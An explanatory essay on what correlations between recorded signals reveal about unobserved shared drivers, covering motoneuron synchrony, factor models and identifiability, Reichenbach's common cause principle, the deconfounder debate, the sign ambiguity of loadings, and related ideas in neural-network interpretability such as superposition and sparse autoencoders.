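# What correlated activity reveals about hidden shared inputs, in brains and in artificial neural networks

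## Shared inputs, correlation and identifiability

Neurons recorded side by side often fire together more than chance would predict. A common explanation is shared input, meaning that an unrecorded source acts on both cells and its ups and downs appear in both records. Psychologists have made the same kind of inference since before modern neuroscience, arguing from correlated test scores to an underlying ability. People who study artificial neural networks face the same problem when two units inside a network respond to the same inputs. In each case, the question is what a correlation between measured signals reveals about an unmeasured source: whether it exists, how strongly it acts, and whether it pushes the signals up or down.

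Muscles are a good example. A motoneuron is a nerve cell in the spinal cord or brainstem that drives a group of muscle fibres, and together the cell and its fibres form a motor unit. The fibres respond to every impulse from their motoneuron, so an electrode in the muscle can record when the motoneuron fires. Farina and Gandevia (2023), in *The neural control of movement*, reproduce a recording that Datta and Stephens made from two motor units in a human hand muscle. The subject held a steady contraction, and one of the units fired about ten times a second. It fired in association with the other unit's impulses a little over twice as often (109% more) as it would have if the two units were independent.

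Those impulses are spikes, brief electrical pulses, all about the same size, that a neuron sends when the voltage across its membrane crosses a threshold. Excitation is input that moves the voltage towards the threshold, and inhibition is input that moves it away or holds it back. Shared input makes the voltages of two motoneurons fluctuate together, and according to *Factors Influencing the Estimates of Correlation between Motor Unit Activities in Humans* this slightly raises the chance that both fire at nearly the same moment. A source that excites both cells would have this effect, as would one that inhibits both, since they would fall silent and recover together.

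### The two-signal model

Covariance measures how two signals vary together. It is calculated by multiplying the signals' deviations from their own averages at each moment, then averaging the products. It is positive if the signals tend to be high at the same times and low at the same times, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which removes the units and leaves a number between −1 and 1.

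The simplest model of a shared input has two equations:

X1 = a1 Z + e1

X2 = a2 Z + e2

X1 and X2 are the measured signals, with their means subtracted. Z is the common driver, an unmeasured variable that influences both signals. The loadings a1 and a2 are signed weights that set how strongly Z affects each signal and in which direction. The noises e1 and e2 cover everything else that affects each signal, and are assumed to be independent of Z and of each other. Because Z is unobserved, its scale is arbitrary, and by convention it has mean 0 and variance 1.

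Multiplying the right-hand sides for X1 and X2 gives four terms. Three of them contain a noise multiplied by something independent of it, so they average to zero. The fourth is a1 a2 Z², and the average of Z² is 1, so Cov(X1, X2) = a1 a2. The same calculation for a single signal gives Var(X1) = a1² + Var(e1) and Var(X2) = a2² + Var(e2).

Statisticians call this a one-factor model. *Tutorial for Bayesian Factor Models* (Dunson and Crainiceanu, 2026) traces factor analysis to Spearman's 1904 work in psychometrics. In its introductory example, Z is an underlying characteristic of a person, and the X's are measurements that it influences.

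Boonstra, Farmer and Breakspear (2016), in *Using Computational Neuroscience to Define Common Input to Spinal Motor Neurons*, discuss an equation of the same form for motoneurons, which they take from Farina and colleagues. In their version, X1 is the synaptic current into the first motoneuron (the current that arrives through its connections from other cells), minus a constant offset. Z is the part of the current that varies in step across all the motoneurons, and e1 is noise private to the first. A rise in Z excites the first motoneuron if a1 is positive and inhibits it if a1 is negative.

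But experimenters usually record spikes rather than currents. In the simplest spiking model, which Boonstra and colleagues also write out, the current charges the membrane until the voltage reaches a threshold. The cell then fires and the voltage drops to a reset value. Firing is far from linear, so the two equations fit the currents better than they fit the spikes. For this reason, Farina and Gandevia warn against interpreting weak synchrony between two motor units as weak common input. The private input to each cell and the threshold both weaken the correlation between the recorded spikes. Physiologists often smooth the spikes into firing rates and fit a version of the model that has many signals and a few factors. *Common inputs to motor units are modulated by force profile* cites work in which two such factors explained most of the common variation in a pair of thigh muscles, and likewise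 in a pair of hand muscles.

An artificial network fits the notation more directly. A typical unit adds up the outputs of the previous layer, each multiplied by a weight, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. X1 and X2 can stand for the totals in two units. Z is then the standardised output of one earlier unit that feeds both, and a1 and a2 are the weights on those two connections, rescaled to match. Everything else in the two sums goes into e1 and e2. The calculation need not involve any randomness. The same input can give the same totals every time, and the variation comes from running many different inputs through the network. The independence of e1 and e2 is much harder to believe here, because the rest of both sums comes from the same earlier layer.

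### Identifiability

Suppose somebody records X1 and X2 for as long as they like and learns their joint distribution exactly. Does that fix a1 and a2?

What correlated activity reveals about hidden shared inputs is a question about identifiability. A parameter is identifiable if only one value of it is consistent with the probability distribution of the measured data and the stated assumptions. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) gives the standard definition for parametric models, which requires the map from parameter values to distributions to be injective, meaning that different values always produce different distributions. If two values produce the same distribution, no method of analysis can distinguish between them.

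The two-signal model fails this test. Let Z and both noises be Gaussian, so that the means, variances and covariance determine the whole distribution, and compare two settings:

| Setting | a1 | a2 | Var(e1) | Var(e2) | Var(X1) | Var(X2) | Cov(X1, X2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

In setting A the driver accounts for 64% of the variance of the first signal and 25% of the second. In setting B these percentages are swapped. The two settings describe the hidden input's effects differently but predict exactly the same data. Frühwirth-Schnatter and Lopes (2018), in *Sparse Bayesian Factor Analysis when the Number of Factors is Unknown*, point out that infinitely many settings fit in this situation, because three observable quantities have to determine four unknowns.

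The product a1 a2 is still identifiable, because it equals the covariance, even though neither factor is. Basse and Bojinov designed their theory so that one can ask whether any function of the parameters is identifiable without first identifying all of them. They also show that the answer depends on which values the assumptions allow. If we know only that a number's square is 4, it could be 2 or −2, but if we also assume it isn't negative, it must be 2. The signs of the loadings are ambiguous in a similar way, because reversing both leaves the product unchanged. Dunson and Crainiceanu resolve this in their model by choosing a sign for the first loading.

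Identifiability is a separate problem from having too little data. Basse and Bojinov credit the economist Tjalling Koopmans with the term, and quote his 1949 description of the subject as "the limits to which inference even from an infinite number of observations is subject". With 100 independent pairs of observations from the distribution in the table, an estimate of the correlation will typically miss 0.4 by about 0.08, and with 10,000 pairs by less than 0.01. More recording reduces that error, but it doesn't make settings A and B any easier to tell apart.

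*Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable, including correlation between Gaussian observations* (2021) deals with parameters that are formally identifiable but cannot be learned from the data a person actually gets. One of its examples is a series of Gaussian observations in which every pair has the same correlation. If that correlation is positive, the series behaves as if someone had drawn a single random offset and added it to every observation. Anyone who sees only one such series and does not know the true mean cannot tell the offset from a different mean, however long the series runs. A common driver that stayed constant through a whole recording would go unnoticed in the same way. To detect it, the experimenter would need many separate recordings, with the driver at a different level in each.

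### Structural and functional common input

In the literature on motoneurons, "shared input" has meant two different things. Boonstra and colleagues think the lack of a definition is the main reason for a dispute in which some researchers held that cooperating muscles share most of their input, while others denied that common input explains synchrony at all.

In 1976, Sears and Stagg were thinking of an axon (the fibre that carries a neuron's spikes) whose branches reach both motoneurons. This is structural common input, where two cells receive input from the same source. Kirkwood and colleagues later found synchrony that branching could not explain. It appeared after a lesion of the direct connections to the motoneurons, and it was loose, with a central peak 40 to 60 milliseconds wide in the cross-correlogram (a histogram of the time differences between the spikes of two neurons). They proposed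 that the cells that send input to the motoneurons were synchronised with one another. Many people now call that common input too, in the functional sense that the inputs to the two cells are correlated, whatever their sources.

Boonstra and colleagues use a small example to distinguish the functional and structural definitions of common input. Two motoneurons each receive input from a different source neuron, and the two sources have correlated spike trains. The motoneurons have common input under the functional definition but not under the structural one, because neither source connects to both.

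Suppose the two sources in this circuit each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.625. Each feeds its own motoneuron with a weight of 0.8, and each motoneuron also receives independent noise with a variance of 0.36. The two input currents then each have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.4. If everything is Gaussian, the currents have the same joint distribution as in settings A and B of the table. It is therefore impossible to tell from the two signals alone whether they came from a single source with two branches or from a pair of correlated sources.

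Boonstra and colleagues prefer the structural definition. They object that the two-signal equation splits the current into correlated and uncorrelated parts without regard to where either comes from. If "common input" just means the correlated part, the claim that common input causes synchrony is true by definition. They propose listing the weight of every source neuron's input to each motoneuron, with negative weights for inhibition. They would then measure the common input to two motoneurons by how well their lists correlate.

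That avoids the circularity, but the measure covers only the listed connections. If the two source neurons in the example correlate because a cell further upstream drives them both, that cell also influences both motoneurons and is an indirect common driver in the two-signal model. An anatomist who examined only the direct connections to the motoneurons would miss it. The measure also leaves out activity, so a branching axon that never fires counts as much as an active one with the same weights.

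### Activations, features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Anyone with a copy of an artificial neural network can read its weights. The remaining terms describe what researchers measure inside such a network.

An activation is the number that a unit outputs for a given input. In a language model, which processes text in pieces called tokens, each unit has one activation for every token. A layer's activations for one token form a list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. The correlation between two units is the correlation between their coordinates over a large collection of text.

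A feature is a direction in that space that represents one property of the input. If the direction lines up with a single unit, that unit alone tracks the property, but usually the direction is spread over many units. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that a satisfactory definition is hard to find. They find it difficult to say why "cat" and "car" look like features while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a broader definition that also includes curved structures. They add a causal condition that activity along the feature must both predict the property and affect how the model handles it.

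Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has units. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature that is active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction, even when the neighbouring features are absent. Two readings can therefore move together because of geometry alone. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress. Units in these models often respond to several unrelated things, but this can also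 happen in networks that have enough units to give each feature its own.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train on the first network's activations to separate such features. It has a dictionary of directions, usually several times as many as the activations have dimensions, and rebuilds each list of activations as a weighted sum of a few of these directions. A dictionary entry with its coefficient is called a latent. In the standard form that Barez and colleagues give, training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activations plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients. The penalty drives most of the coefficients to zero.

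Whether an SAE learns the right dictionary is again a question of identifiability, but the word has more than one meaning here. Barez and colleagues call an SAE identifiable if training recovers the features that generated the activations, apart from their order and scale. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) requires that independent trainings on unlimited data arrive at about the same dictionary and coefficients, apart from order and sign. The second condition is easier to check because it doesn't require knowing the true features. It is also weaker, since a training method that settled on the same wrong dictionary every time would satisfy it.

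## What a correlation shows about the existence and strength of a hidden driver

### Reichenbach's common cause principle

The best-known argument from correlation to a shared cause is the common cause principle, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach set out in *The Direction of Time* (1956). According to the principle, if two events occur together more often than they would by chance, either one causes the other or an earlier event causes both. Such a common cause must make each event more likely. It must also screen the events off from each other, so that once we know whether the cause occurred, learning that one event happened doesn't change the probability of the other.

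Reichenbach's example was a travelling theatre troupe, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives a numerical version. The leading man and the leading lady usually eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is bad on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after bad food and 0.1 otherwise. Each is then ill on 17% of nights, and both are ill on 7.3%, compared with about 2.9% if the illnesses were independent. Bad food explains all of the excess, because the illnesses are independent once we know whether the food was bad. Still, on a night when both actors are ill, the probability that the food was bad is only 88%. The correlation is evidence that a common cause exists, but it doesn't prove that the food was bad on a given night.

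The driver in the two-signal model screens off X1 from X2 in the same way, because at any fixed value of Z only the noises e1 and e2 vary, and they are independent by assumption. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory where this assumption fails. The factory starts a random process that yields a chemical 80% of the time and releases a pollutant exactly when it yields the chemical. Once the process has started, the chemical and the pollutant occur together with probability 0.8, whereas independence would make it 0.64. Starting the process causes both but doesn't screen them off, because e1 and e2 are correlated in this case. Clark Glymour objected that nobody has ever found such a factory.

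Correlations can also come from how the data were selected. UC Davis' *Chapter 8*, a teaching text on selection bias, uses the example of a treatment during pregnancy. If the treatment and fetal malformations both affect whether a pregnancy ends in a live birth, a study restricted to live births will find the two associated, even if the treatment has no effect on malformations. Selection can also create correlations between recorded signals. If two independent Gaussian signals have equal variance and we keep only the moments when their sum is above its average, their correlation in the remaining data is about −0.47, even though they have no shared driver and no connection between them.

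In Elliott Sober's counterexample to Reichenbach, sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so bread tends to be more expensive in years when the water is higher. There is no reason to think the two share a cause. Defenders of Reichenbach usually reply that successive years aren't independent draws from a stable distribution, so their frequencies don't estimate any probability. This reply may exclude too much, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An actor who is ill today is more likely to be ill tomorrow, so successive days in the theatre troupe example aren't independent either.

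A common mistake in analysing neural recordings is to treat neighbouring samples as independent, which makes a recording look far more informative than it is. According to *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, slow drift, for instance from a probe that moves in the brain, can make unrelated signals look significantly correlated. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, simulated neurons whose firing rates wandered at random passed a standard test for neurons that track the value of an action. *Robust Statistical Detection of Power-Law Cross-Correlation* gives a deliberately absurd example, in which a standard method found apparent cross-correlations between a few minutes of one person's brain activity and ten years of the Dow Jones index. They disappeared under a proper significance test.

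Even a genuine correlation cannot rule out a hidden common cause. Mathematicians have proved that any classical probability model can be extended to a larger one in which every correlation has a common cause that meets Reichenbach's conditions. The claim that a hidden driver exists is therefore testable only with added conditions, such as that the driver acts linearly or that a single driver accounts for several correlations.

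### Three causal structures behind one correlation

Let X1 and X2 be Gaussian signals with variance 1 and correlation 0.42. At least three different arrangements produce exactly this:

- X1 causes X2, with X2 = 0.42 X1 + noise, where the noise is independent of X1 and has variance 0.82.
- X2 causes X1, with the same equation the other way round.
- A common driver causes both, with X1 = 0.7 Z + e1 and X2 = 0.6 Z + e2, where the noises have variances 0.51 and 0.64.

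Each of these causal arrangements gives the two signals variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.42, so passive recording cannot distinguish between them, as with settings A and B earlier. The same is true for any correlation ρ between −1 and 1. Either signal can cause the other with weight ρ, or a common driver can act on both with loadings whose product is ρ. For instance, both loadings can have size √|ρ|, with opposite signs if ρ is negative. Mixtures of direct and common causes can also produce the same correlation.

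Changing X1 from outside would distinguish the first arrangement from the other two, because X2 would respond only in the first. Non-Gaussian data can also help distinguish the three arrangements under some assumptions.

Recording the suspected driver, Z, may not settle whether it is a common cause. If Z screens off X1 from X2, the result fits a common cause and two chains equally well. In one chain, X1 acts on Z and Z acts on X2, and the other runs in the opposite direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* makes the general point that a variable can satisfy all of Reichenbach's conditions without being a common cause.

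### Two, three and four signals

If we assume a single linear driver, the remaining question is how strongly it acts. Each signal has two unknowns, its loading on the driver and its noise variance. We can measure the signal's variance and its covariances with all the other signals.

| Signals | Variances and covariances | Unknowns | Result for one driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | Many sets of loadings fit |
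| 3 | 6 | 6 | The sizes of the loadings follow from the data |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | The data must also satisfy two independent equations |

Write c12 for the covariance of X1 and X2, and so on. With three signals, the one-driver model gives

c12 = a1 a2, c13 = a1 a3, c23 = a2 a3.

Multiply the first two equations and divide by the third. The loadings a2 and a3 cancel, which leaves

a1² = c12 c13 / c23,

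provided that c23 is not zero. The same steps give a2² = c12 c23 / c13 and a3² = c13 c23 / c12.

For example, if all three variances are 1 and c12 = 0.42, c13 = 0.35 and c23 = 0.30, then a1² = 0.42 × 0.35 / 0.30 = 0.49, a2² = 0.36 and a3² = 0.25. The loadings have sizes 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and the driver accounts for 49%, 36% and 25% of the variances. The overall sign of the loadings remains unknown, because reversing all three signs gives the same covariances.

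Without the third signal, we would know only that a1 a2 = 0.42 and that neither loading is larger than 1 in size, since the driver can't account for more than all of a signal's variance. Any size of a1 from 0.42 to 1 would fit, so the driver could account for anything between 18% and 100% of X1's variance. At the upper end, X1 has no noise of its own and is a copy of Z, possibly with its sign reversed, so the driver model becomes the model in which X1 causes X2. At the lower end, X2 is the copy of Z, and the driver model becomes the one in which X2 causes X1.

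Although three signals give as many quantities as there are unknowns, many sets of correlations fit no single driver. Multiplying the three covariances gives

c12 c13 c23 = (a1 a2 a3)²,

and a square cannot be negative. Three signals that are all anticorrelated with one another therefore rule out a single linear driver. So do three signals with one negative and two positive correlations. There is also a condition on sizes. If c12 and c13 are both 0.8 and c23 is 0.5, the formula gives a1² = 1.28, and X1 would need a negative noise variance. Any correlation must be at least as large in size as the product of the other two. Shiers, Zwiernik and colleagues (2015), in *The correlation space of Gaussian latent tree models*, calculated that only 2/π², or about 20%, of the space of possible correlations among three signals satisfies both conditions. They also proved that the conditions hold for linear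 drivers whether or not the data are Gaussian, as long as the variances are finite.

Two drivers can sometimes explain correlations that a single driver can't. For example, if every pair among three signals has a correlation of −0.3, two drivers fit the data exactly. Each signal's loadings on the two drivers define an arrow in a plane, and the arrows give the right correlations when they are 120 degrees apart and share a suitable length.

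Even a set of correlations that passes these checks is weak evidence that the driver exists. In the example, X1 could drive X2 with weight 0.42, and both could drive X3, with weights of about 0.27 and 0.19. This would reproduce all three covariances without a hidden variable. The data do exclude a simpler model in which X1 alone drives the other two, because c23 would then be 0.42 × 0.35, or about 0.15, not 0.30.

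A fourth signal allows a sharper test. For one driver, the products c12 c34, c13 c24 and c14 c23 must all be equal, because each of them is a1 a2 a3 a4. The three differences between these products, called tetrads, must therefore be zero, though only two of these conditions are independent. Suppose X4 has a loading of 0.4 on the driver in the example. Then c14 = 0.28, c24 = 0.24 and c34 = 0.20, and all three products are 0.084. If c34 were 0.40 instead, c12 c34 would be twice as large as the other products, and one driver could not explain the data. X3 and X4 might share a second source, or one of them might act directly on the other.

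Tetrads calculated from a finite recording are never exactly zero. Drton, Sturmfels and Sullivant (2008), in *Algebraic Factor Analysis*, propose dividing a sample tetrad by an estimate of its standard error. If the true tetrad is zero, the result approaches a standard normal distribution as the sample grows, so a value beyond about 2 in either direction is evidence against a single driver. Their proof requires independent samples, so drift is a problem here too. The proof also fails if all four covariances in the tetrad are zero, so the test needs signals that are correlated.

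Four signals that pass the tetrad test are stronger evidence for a single driver than any pair of correlated signals can be. But direct connections among the four signals can produce any covariances, including ones whose tetrads are zero. The weights of those connections would have to be finely balanced to make the tetrads zero. Ruling this out requires assuming that such coincidences don't occur, which is reasonable in many cases but doesn't come from the data.

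### Several drivers and rotation

Real signals usually have more than one hidden source. With two drivers, each signal has two loadings, and the covariance of two signals is the sum of two products of loadings, one for each driver. More signals are then needed before their covariances can contradict the model. According to Drton and colleagues, two drivers impose no equation on the covariances of four signals and exactly one on the covariances of five, a fifth-degree polynomial called the pentad, which Kelley derived in 1935.

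More signals don't settle what the individual drivers are, however. Let Z1 and Z2 be independent Gaussian drivers with variance 1, and define two new variables:

W1 = (Z1 + Z2)/√2

W2 = (Z2 − Z1)/√2

W1 and W2 also have variance 1 and are also independent. Any signal that is a weighted sum of the Z's plus noise is equally a weighted sum of the W's plus the same noise. Here are three signals in both descriptions:

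| Signal | Loading on Z1 | Loading on Z2 | Loading on W1 | Loading on W2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| X2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| X3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0 |

Both sets of loadings give c12 = 0, c13 = 0.4 and c23 = 0.4. X1 and X2 have no Z in common, but they share two W's, whose contributions to their covariance cancel. X3 is driven by two Z's but only one W.

The two loadings of a signal can be treated as the coordinates of an arrow. The covariances depend only on the lengths of the arrows and the angles between them, and rotating the coordinate axes changes neither. The rotation here is 45 degrees, but any other angle would also leave the covariances unchanged. If the matrix Λ holds the loadings and Q is a rotation matrix, then (ΛQ)(ΛQ)ᵀ = ΛQQᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ, because QQᵀ is the identity. This holds for any number of signals and any number of drivers above one.

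So the covariances can at best show how much of a signal's variance comes from all the shared drivers together, which is 64% for X1 in either description, but not how much comes from each driver. To choose a rotation, researchers have to add a preference, such as giving each signal as few non-zero loadings as possible. Here that would favour the Z's, which have two zero loadings where the other description has one. Whether this preference identifies the physical sources depends on whether their connections really are sparse. If the drivers are non-Gaussian, that can sometimes determine the rotation too.

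### The dispute over the deconfounder

With enough signals, we can estimate a hidden driver almost as well as if we had recorded it. Suppose one driver acts on every signal with a loading of 0.5, and each signal has variance 1. The best linear estimate of the driver's value at each moment captures 50% of its variance with three signals, 91% with 30 and 99% with 300. Could we then treat the driver as recorded, and use it to find out what the signals themselves cause?

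Wang and Blei (2018), in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, proposed using the correlations among many possible causes to adjust for an unobserved confounder that affects both the causes and an outcome. In a brain, the causes might be the activity of many recorded neurons, and the outcome the firing of a cell downstream. Their algorithm, the deconfounder, fits a factor model to the causes and checks how well it predicts held-out data. It then infers the hidden factor for each case and adjusts for this "substitute confounder" when it estimates the causes' effects on the outcome. Wang and Blei argued that if the causes are independent of one another given some variable, that variable must capture every confounder that affects several of them. A confounder that affects only one cause doesn't make it correlate with the others, so they had to assume that there were no such confounders.

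D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, attacked the argument with a linear Gaussian example. A small version shows the difficulty. Take three causes with variance 1, each with a loading of 0.71 on U, so that every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Let Y have variance 1 and a covariance of 0.4 with each cause. If every cause affects Y with weight b, and U affects it with weight g, then 2b + 0.71g = 0.4. Many solutions fit, among them these:

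| Effect of each cause, b | Effect of the confounder, g | Noise variance of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| −0.1 | 0.85 | 0.58 |

The causes raise Y in the first row, have no effect on it in the second and lower it in the third, yet all three rows predict the same data. Three signals are enough to determine the sizes of the loadings in the factor model for the causes, but the data don't reveal how much of the covariance with Y runs through U. D'Amour also showed that adding causes need not help. In his construction, the loadings shrink as the number of causes grows. The causes never fully determine U, however many there are, and the range of possible effects stays just as wide relative to the true effects.

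If the causes do reveal the hidden confounder, a different problem appears, which statisticians call a failure of overlap, or positivity. D'Amour considered a confounder U that is either 0 or 1 and shifts the probability that each of many binary causes is active. With enough causes, the share that is active reveals U almost perfectly. But then a pattern of causes that occurs when U is 0 practically never occurs when U is 1, so the data can't show how that pattern would affect the outcome Y when U is 1. If U is 1 in 30% of cases, this leaves the probability of the outcome if that pattern were imposed uncertain by up to 0.3. D'Amour proved that without restrictions on how Y depends on U and the causes, the causes' effects on Y can be identified only where there is no confounding.

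In *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020) instead challenged the deconfounder's logic. Let W be the outcome a person would have under some fixed setting of the causes. Adjusting for a variable removes confounding if, at each of its values, the causes taken together are independent of W. Suppose A1 and A2 are independent fair coin flips, W is 1 exactly when they differ, and the substitute confounder is a third, unrelated coin flip. The causes are independent of each other given the third flip, as the deconfounder requires, and each cause is independent of W. But A1 and A2 together determine W, so adjusting for the third flip doesn't remove the confounding.

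Wang and Blei (2020), in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder*, replied that the counterexamples violate their assumptions, which they restated more tightly with help from Imai and Jiang. Some variable must make the causes independent of one another and also remove all the confounding that recorded variables don't account for. Every variable that minimally makes the causes independent must also be the same function of the causes. The unrelated coin fails this second requirement because it can't be calculated from A1 and A2.

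In an update to their note, Ogburn and colleagues accepted that these assumptions suffice to control for confounding, but called the resulting claim "unsurprising and uncontroversial". They also argued that the repair undermines the original theorems, which use the expected outcome at a given setting of the causes and a given value of the substitute confounder. If the confounder is a function of the causes, most such combinations cannot occur, so their expected outcome is undefined, just as it is for cases where A is 1 and A² is 10. Wang and Blei had already conceded that a pinpointed confounder violates overlap for the full set of causes, and said that their theorems therefore rest on further technical assumptions.

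The critics have the stronger case about what the data alone can establish. *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2019) praises the method for opening a new line of research but also agrees that it needs additional restrictions, which may severely limit its use. But the objections concern the effects of the causes on Y. They don't apply to the more modest use of a factor model to estimate a driver's momentary value from many signals when there is already good reason to believe the model.

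Neuroscientists have another reason to be cautious about the deconfounder. In an earlier reply to Ogburn and colleagues, also titled *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2019), Wang and Blei advised against using it when the causes affect one another, as in a time series. Recorded neurons often affect one another, and their activity is a time series.

D'Amour suggested recording proxies, which are extra variables that the hidden driver U influences but that have no causal connection to the causes or the outcome. In a simulation with 15,000 data points, he added a weak penalty that would normally be harmless and could use it to move the estimated effect to almost any value that fitted the data. Once he added two proxies, the penalty hardly mattered, although the estimates still varied considerably from run to run.

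For records of many sequences of decisions, *Two-way Deconfounder for Off-policy Evaluation in Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead assumes that each hidden influence is specific to either one sequence or one point in time. Both kinds can then be estimated from repeated observations as the sequences become longer and more numerous, so the confounder does not need to be a function of the actions.

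## Why a covariance cannot give the sign of a shared driver

Under the one-driver model, three signals are enough to determine the sizes of the loadings, but even with more signals, we can't tell whether the driver raises them or lowers them.

To see why, let Z keep its natural units instead of scaling its variance to 1. The covariance of two signals is then

Cov(X1, X2) = a1 a2 Var(Z).

The variance of Z is positive, so the covariance has the same sign as the product of the loadings, a1 a2. Suppose Var(Z) is 1. A driver that excites both signals, with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5, gives a covariance of 0.4, and so does a driver that inhibits both, with loadings of −0.8 and −0.5. If the loadings keep these sizes but have opposite signs, the covariance is −0.4, whichever signal the driver excites.

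The same thing happens with any number of signals. If we replace every loading ai with −ai, each covariance becomes (−ai)(−aj) Var(Z), which equals ai aj Var(Z). Each variance depends on ai only through ai², so it doesn't change either. Anything that depends only on variances and covariances, including the correlations and the tetrads, therefore also stays the same.

The covariances do give the relative signs of the loadings. Suppose three signals, X1, X2 and X3, have variances of 1 and covariances c12 = 0.42, c13 = −0.35 and c23 = −0.30. The loadings are then either 0.7, 0.6 and −0.5, or −0.7, −0.6 and 0.5. In both cases the driver moves X1 and X2 together and X3 the opposite way. If we learned from another source that the driver excites X3, we could conclude that it inhibits X1 and X2.

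With several independent drivers, the covariances leave the sign of each one undetermined. *Matching Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* (Sturma, Kranzlmüller and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five signals and two drivers, one acting on four of the signals and the other on three. The zeros in the loadings rule out the rotations described earlier, and for almost all values of the other loadings, the covariances determine their sizes. But we can still reverse all the loadings of either driver without changing any covariance, so four sets of signed loadings fit the data, and with ten such drivers there would be 1,024.

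### When the sign is a convention and when it is a fact

How much the unknown sign matters depends on what the shared driver Z is. In psychology, Z is often just a name for whatever the test items have in common, and researchers can choose which end of the scale to call high.

Tang, Boker and Tong (2024), in *Are the Signs of Factor Loadings Arbitrary in Confirmatory Factor Analysis?*, came across this choice of sign by accident when they reanalysed data from 227 adolescents who had answered a 27-item depression questionnaire at about 13 and again at about 16. A one-factor model gave positive loadings at both ages. When they removed 12 people who hadn't finished the second questionnaire, the loadings at age 13 all became negative but stayed close in size to those at age 16. The software had returned the mirror-image solution, in which a high value of the factor means less depression.

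Replacing Z by −Z and reversing the signs of all its loadings only changes the convention here, and choosing the sign of one loading fixes that convention, as in Dunson and Crainiceanu's model. *Multi-study factor regression model* (2023) applies factor analysis to nutrition data. The individual signs don't matter for interpretation there, and only the contrast between them helps to name a factor.

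If Z has a fixed meaning, such as the number of spikes that a particular cell fires, the sign depends on the cell's connections and we can no longer choose it for convenience. Silencing the cell would make both recorded neurons fire less if it excites them, and more if it inhibits them. A rule that one loading must be positive then becomes a hypothesis that may be false.

Tang and colleagues simulated what happens when such a hypothesis is wrong. They generated data from three signals with loadings of size 0.7 and fitted a model that fixed the first loading at 1, a common default. When the true first loading was negative, the other loadings came out with the wrong signs too. The quality of the fit could not reveal the error, because the reversed model predicts the same covariances.

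Recording the driver reveals the sign, because Cov(Z, X1) = a1 Var(Z), which has the same sign as a1. *Latent kinetic Ising models of neural spike trains* (2026) describes a more elaborate test of this kind, using 98 seconds of spikes from a simulated network of 30 excitatory and 10 inhibitory neurons. The method started with equal odds that each neuron was excitatory or inhibitory, and it classified all 40 correctly. But the data included every neuron's spikes, and the neurons received no shared input from outside the network, so the result doesn't apply to a driver whose activity wasn't recorded.

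### Symmetric drivers

Covariance is only one summary of the data, so perhaps some other statistic reveals the sign. For a symmetric driver, none does. Suppose that Z has mean 0 and that every value is exactly as likely as its negative, as with a Gaussian. Then Z and −Z have the same distribution. Since the noises are independent of Z, the pair

(a1 Z + e1, a2 Z + e2)

has the same joint distribution as

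(−a1 Z + e1, −a2 Z + e2).

An exciter and an inhibitor of the same strength would therefore produce signals with the same joint distribution, including all higher-order statistics, even if the noises are skewed. Neurons turn their inputs into spikes nonlinearly, but if each cell follows the same rule in both cases, the spikes will also have the same joint distribution.

Passive recording can reveal the sign only if something breaks this symmetry. Excitation and inhibition might have different time courses, and physiologists have tried a test based on this idea on motoneurons. The driver's output might also be skewed, as it is for a cell that is usually silent and occasionally fires. In that case, third-order statistics can sometimes reveal the sign.

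### A hidden unit with two states

Huang (2015), in *Effects of hidden nodes on network structure inference*, analyses a small system that shows what the average activity adds. One hidden unit z connects to two visible units, s1 and s2, and each unit is either +1 or −1. The probability of any combination of states is proportional to

exp(J s1 z + J s2 z + h z).

The visible units tend to take the same value as the hidden unit when the coupling J is positive, and the opposite value when J is negative. The hidden unit is more likely to be +1 when its bias h is positive, and −1 when h is negative. The visible units have no bias and no direct connection to each other.

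At a fixed value of z, the visible units are independent and each has an average of tanh(Jz). The function tanh rises from −1 to 1, and tanh(−x) = −tanh x, so this average equals z tanh J. The hidden unit has an average of tanh h, because the visible units add the same factor to the probabilities of its two states. Each visible unit therefore has a mean of

tanh J tanh h.

The average of s1 s2 is z² tanh² J, or just tanh² J, because z² is always 1. Subtracting the product of the two means gives

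Cov(s1, s2) = tanh² J (1 − tanh² h).

Huang's formulas are longer but simplify to these. The factor 1 − tanh² h is the variance of z, so the covariance is again a1 a2 Var(Z), with both loadings equal to tanh J. The covariance shrinks as the bias h grows in either direction, because a strongly biased hidden unit rarely changes state and so has little variance.
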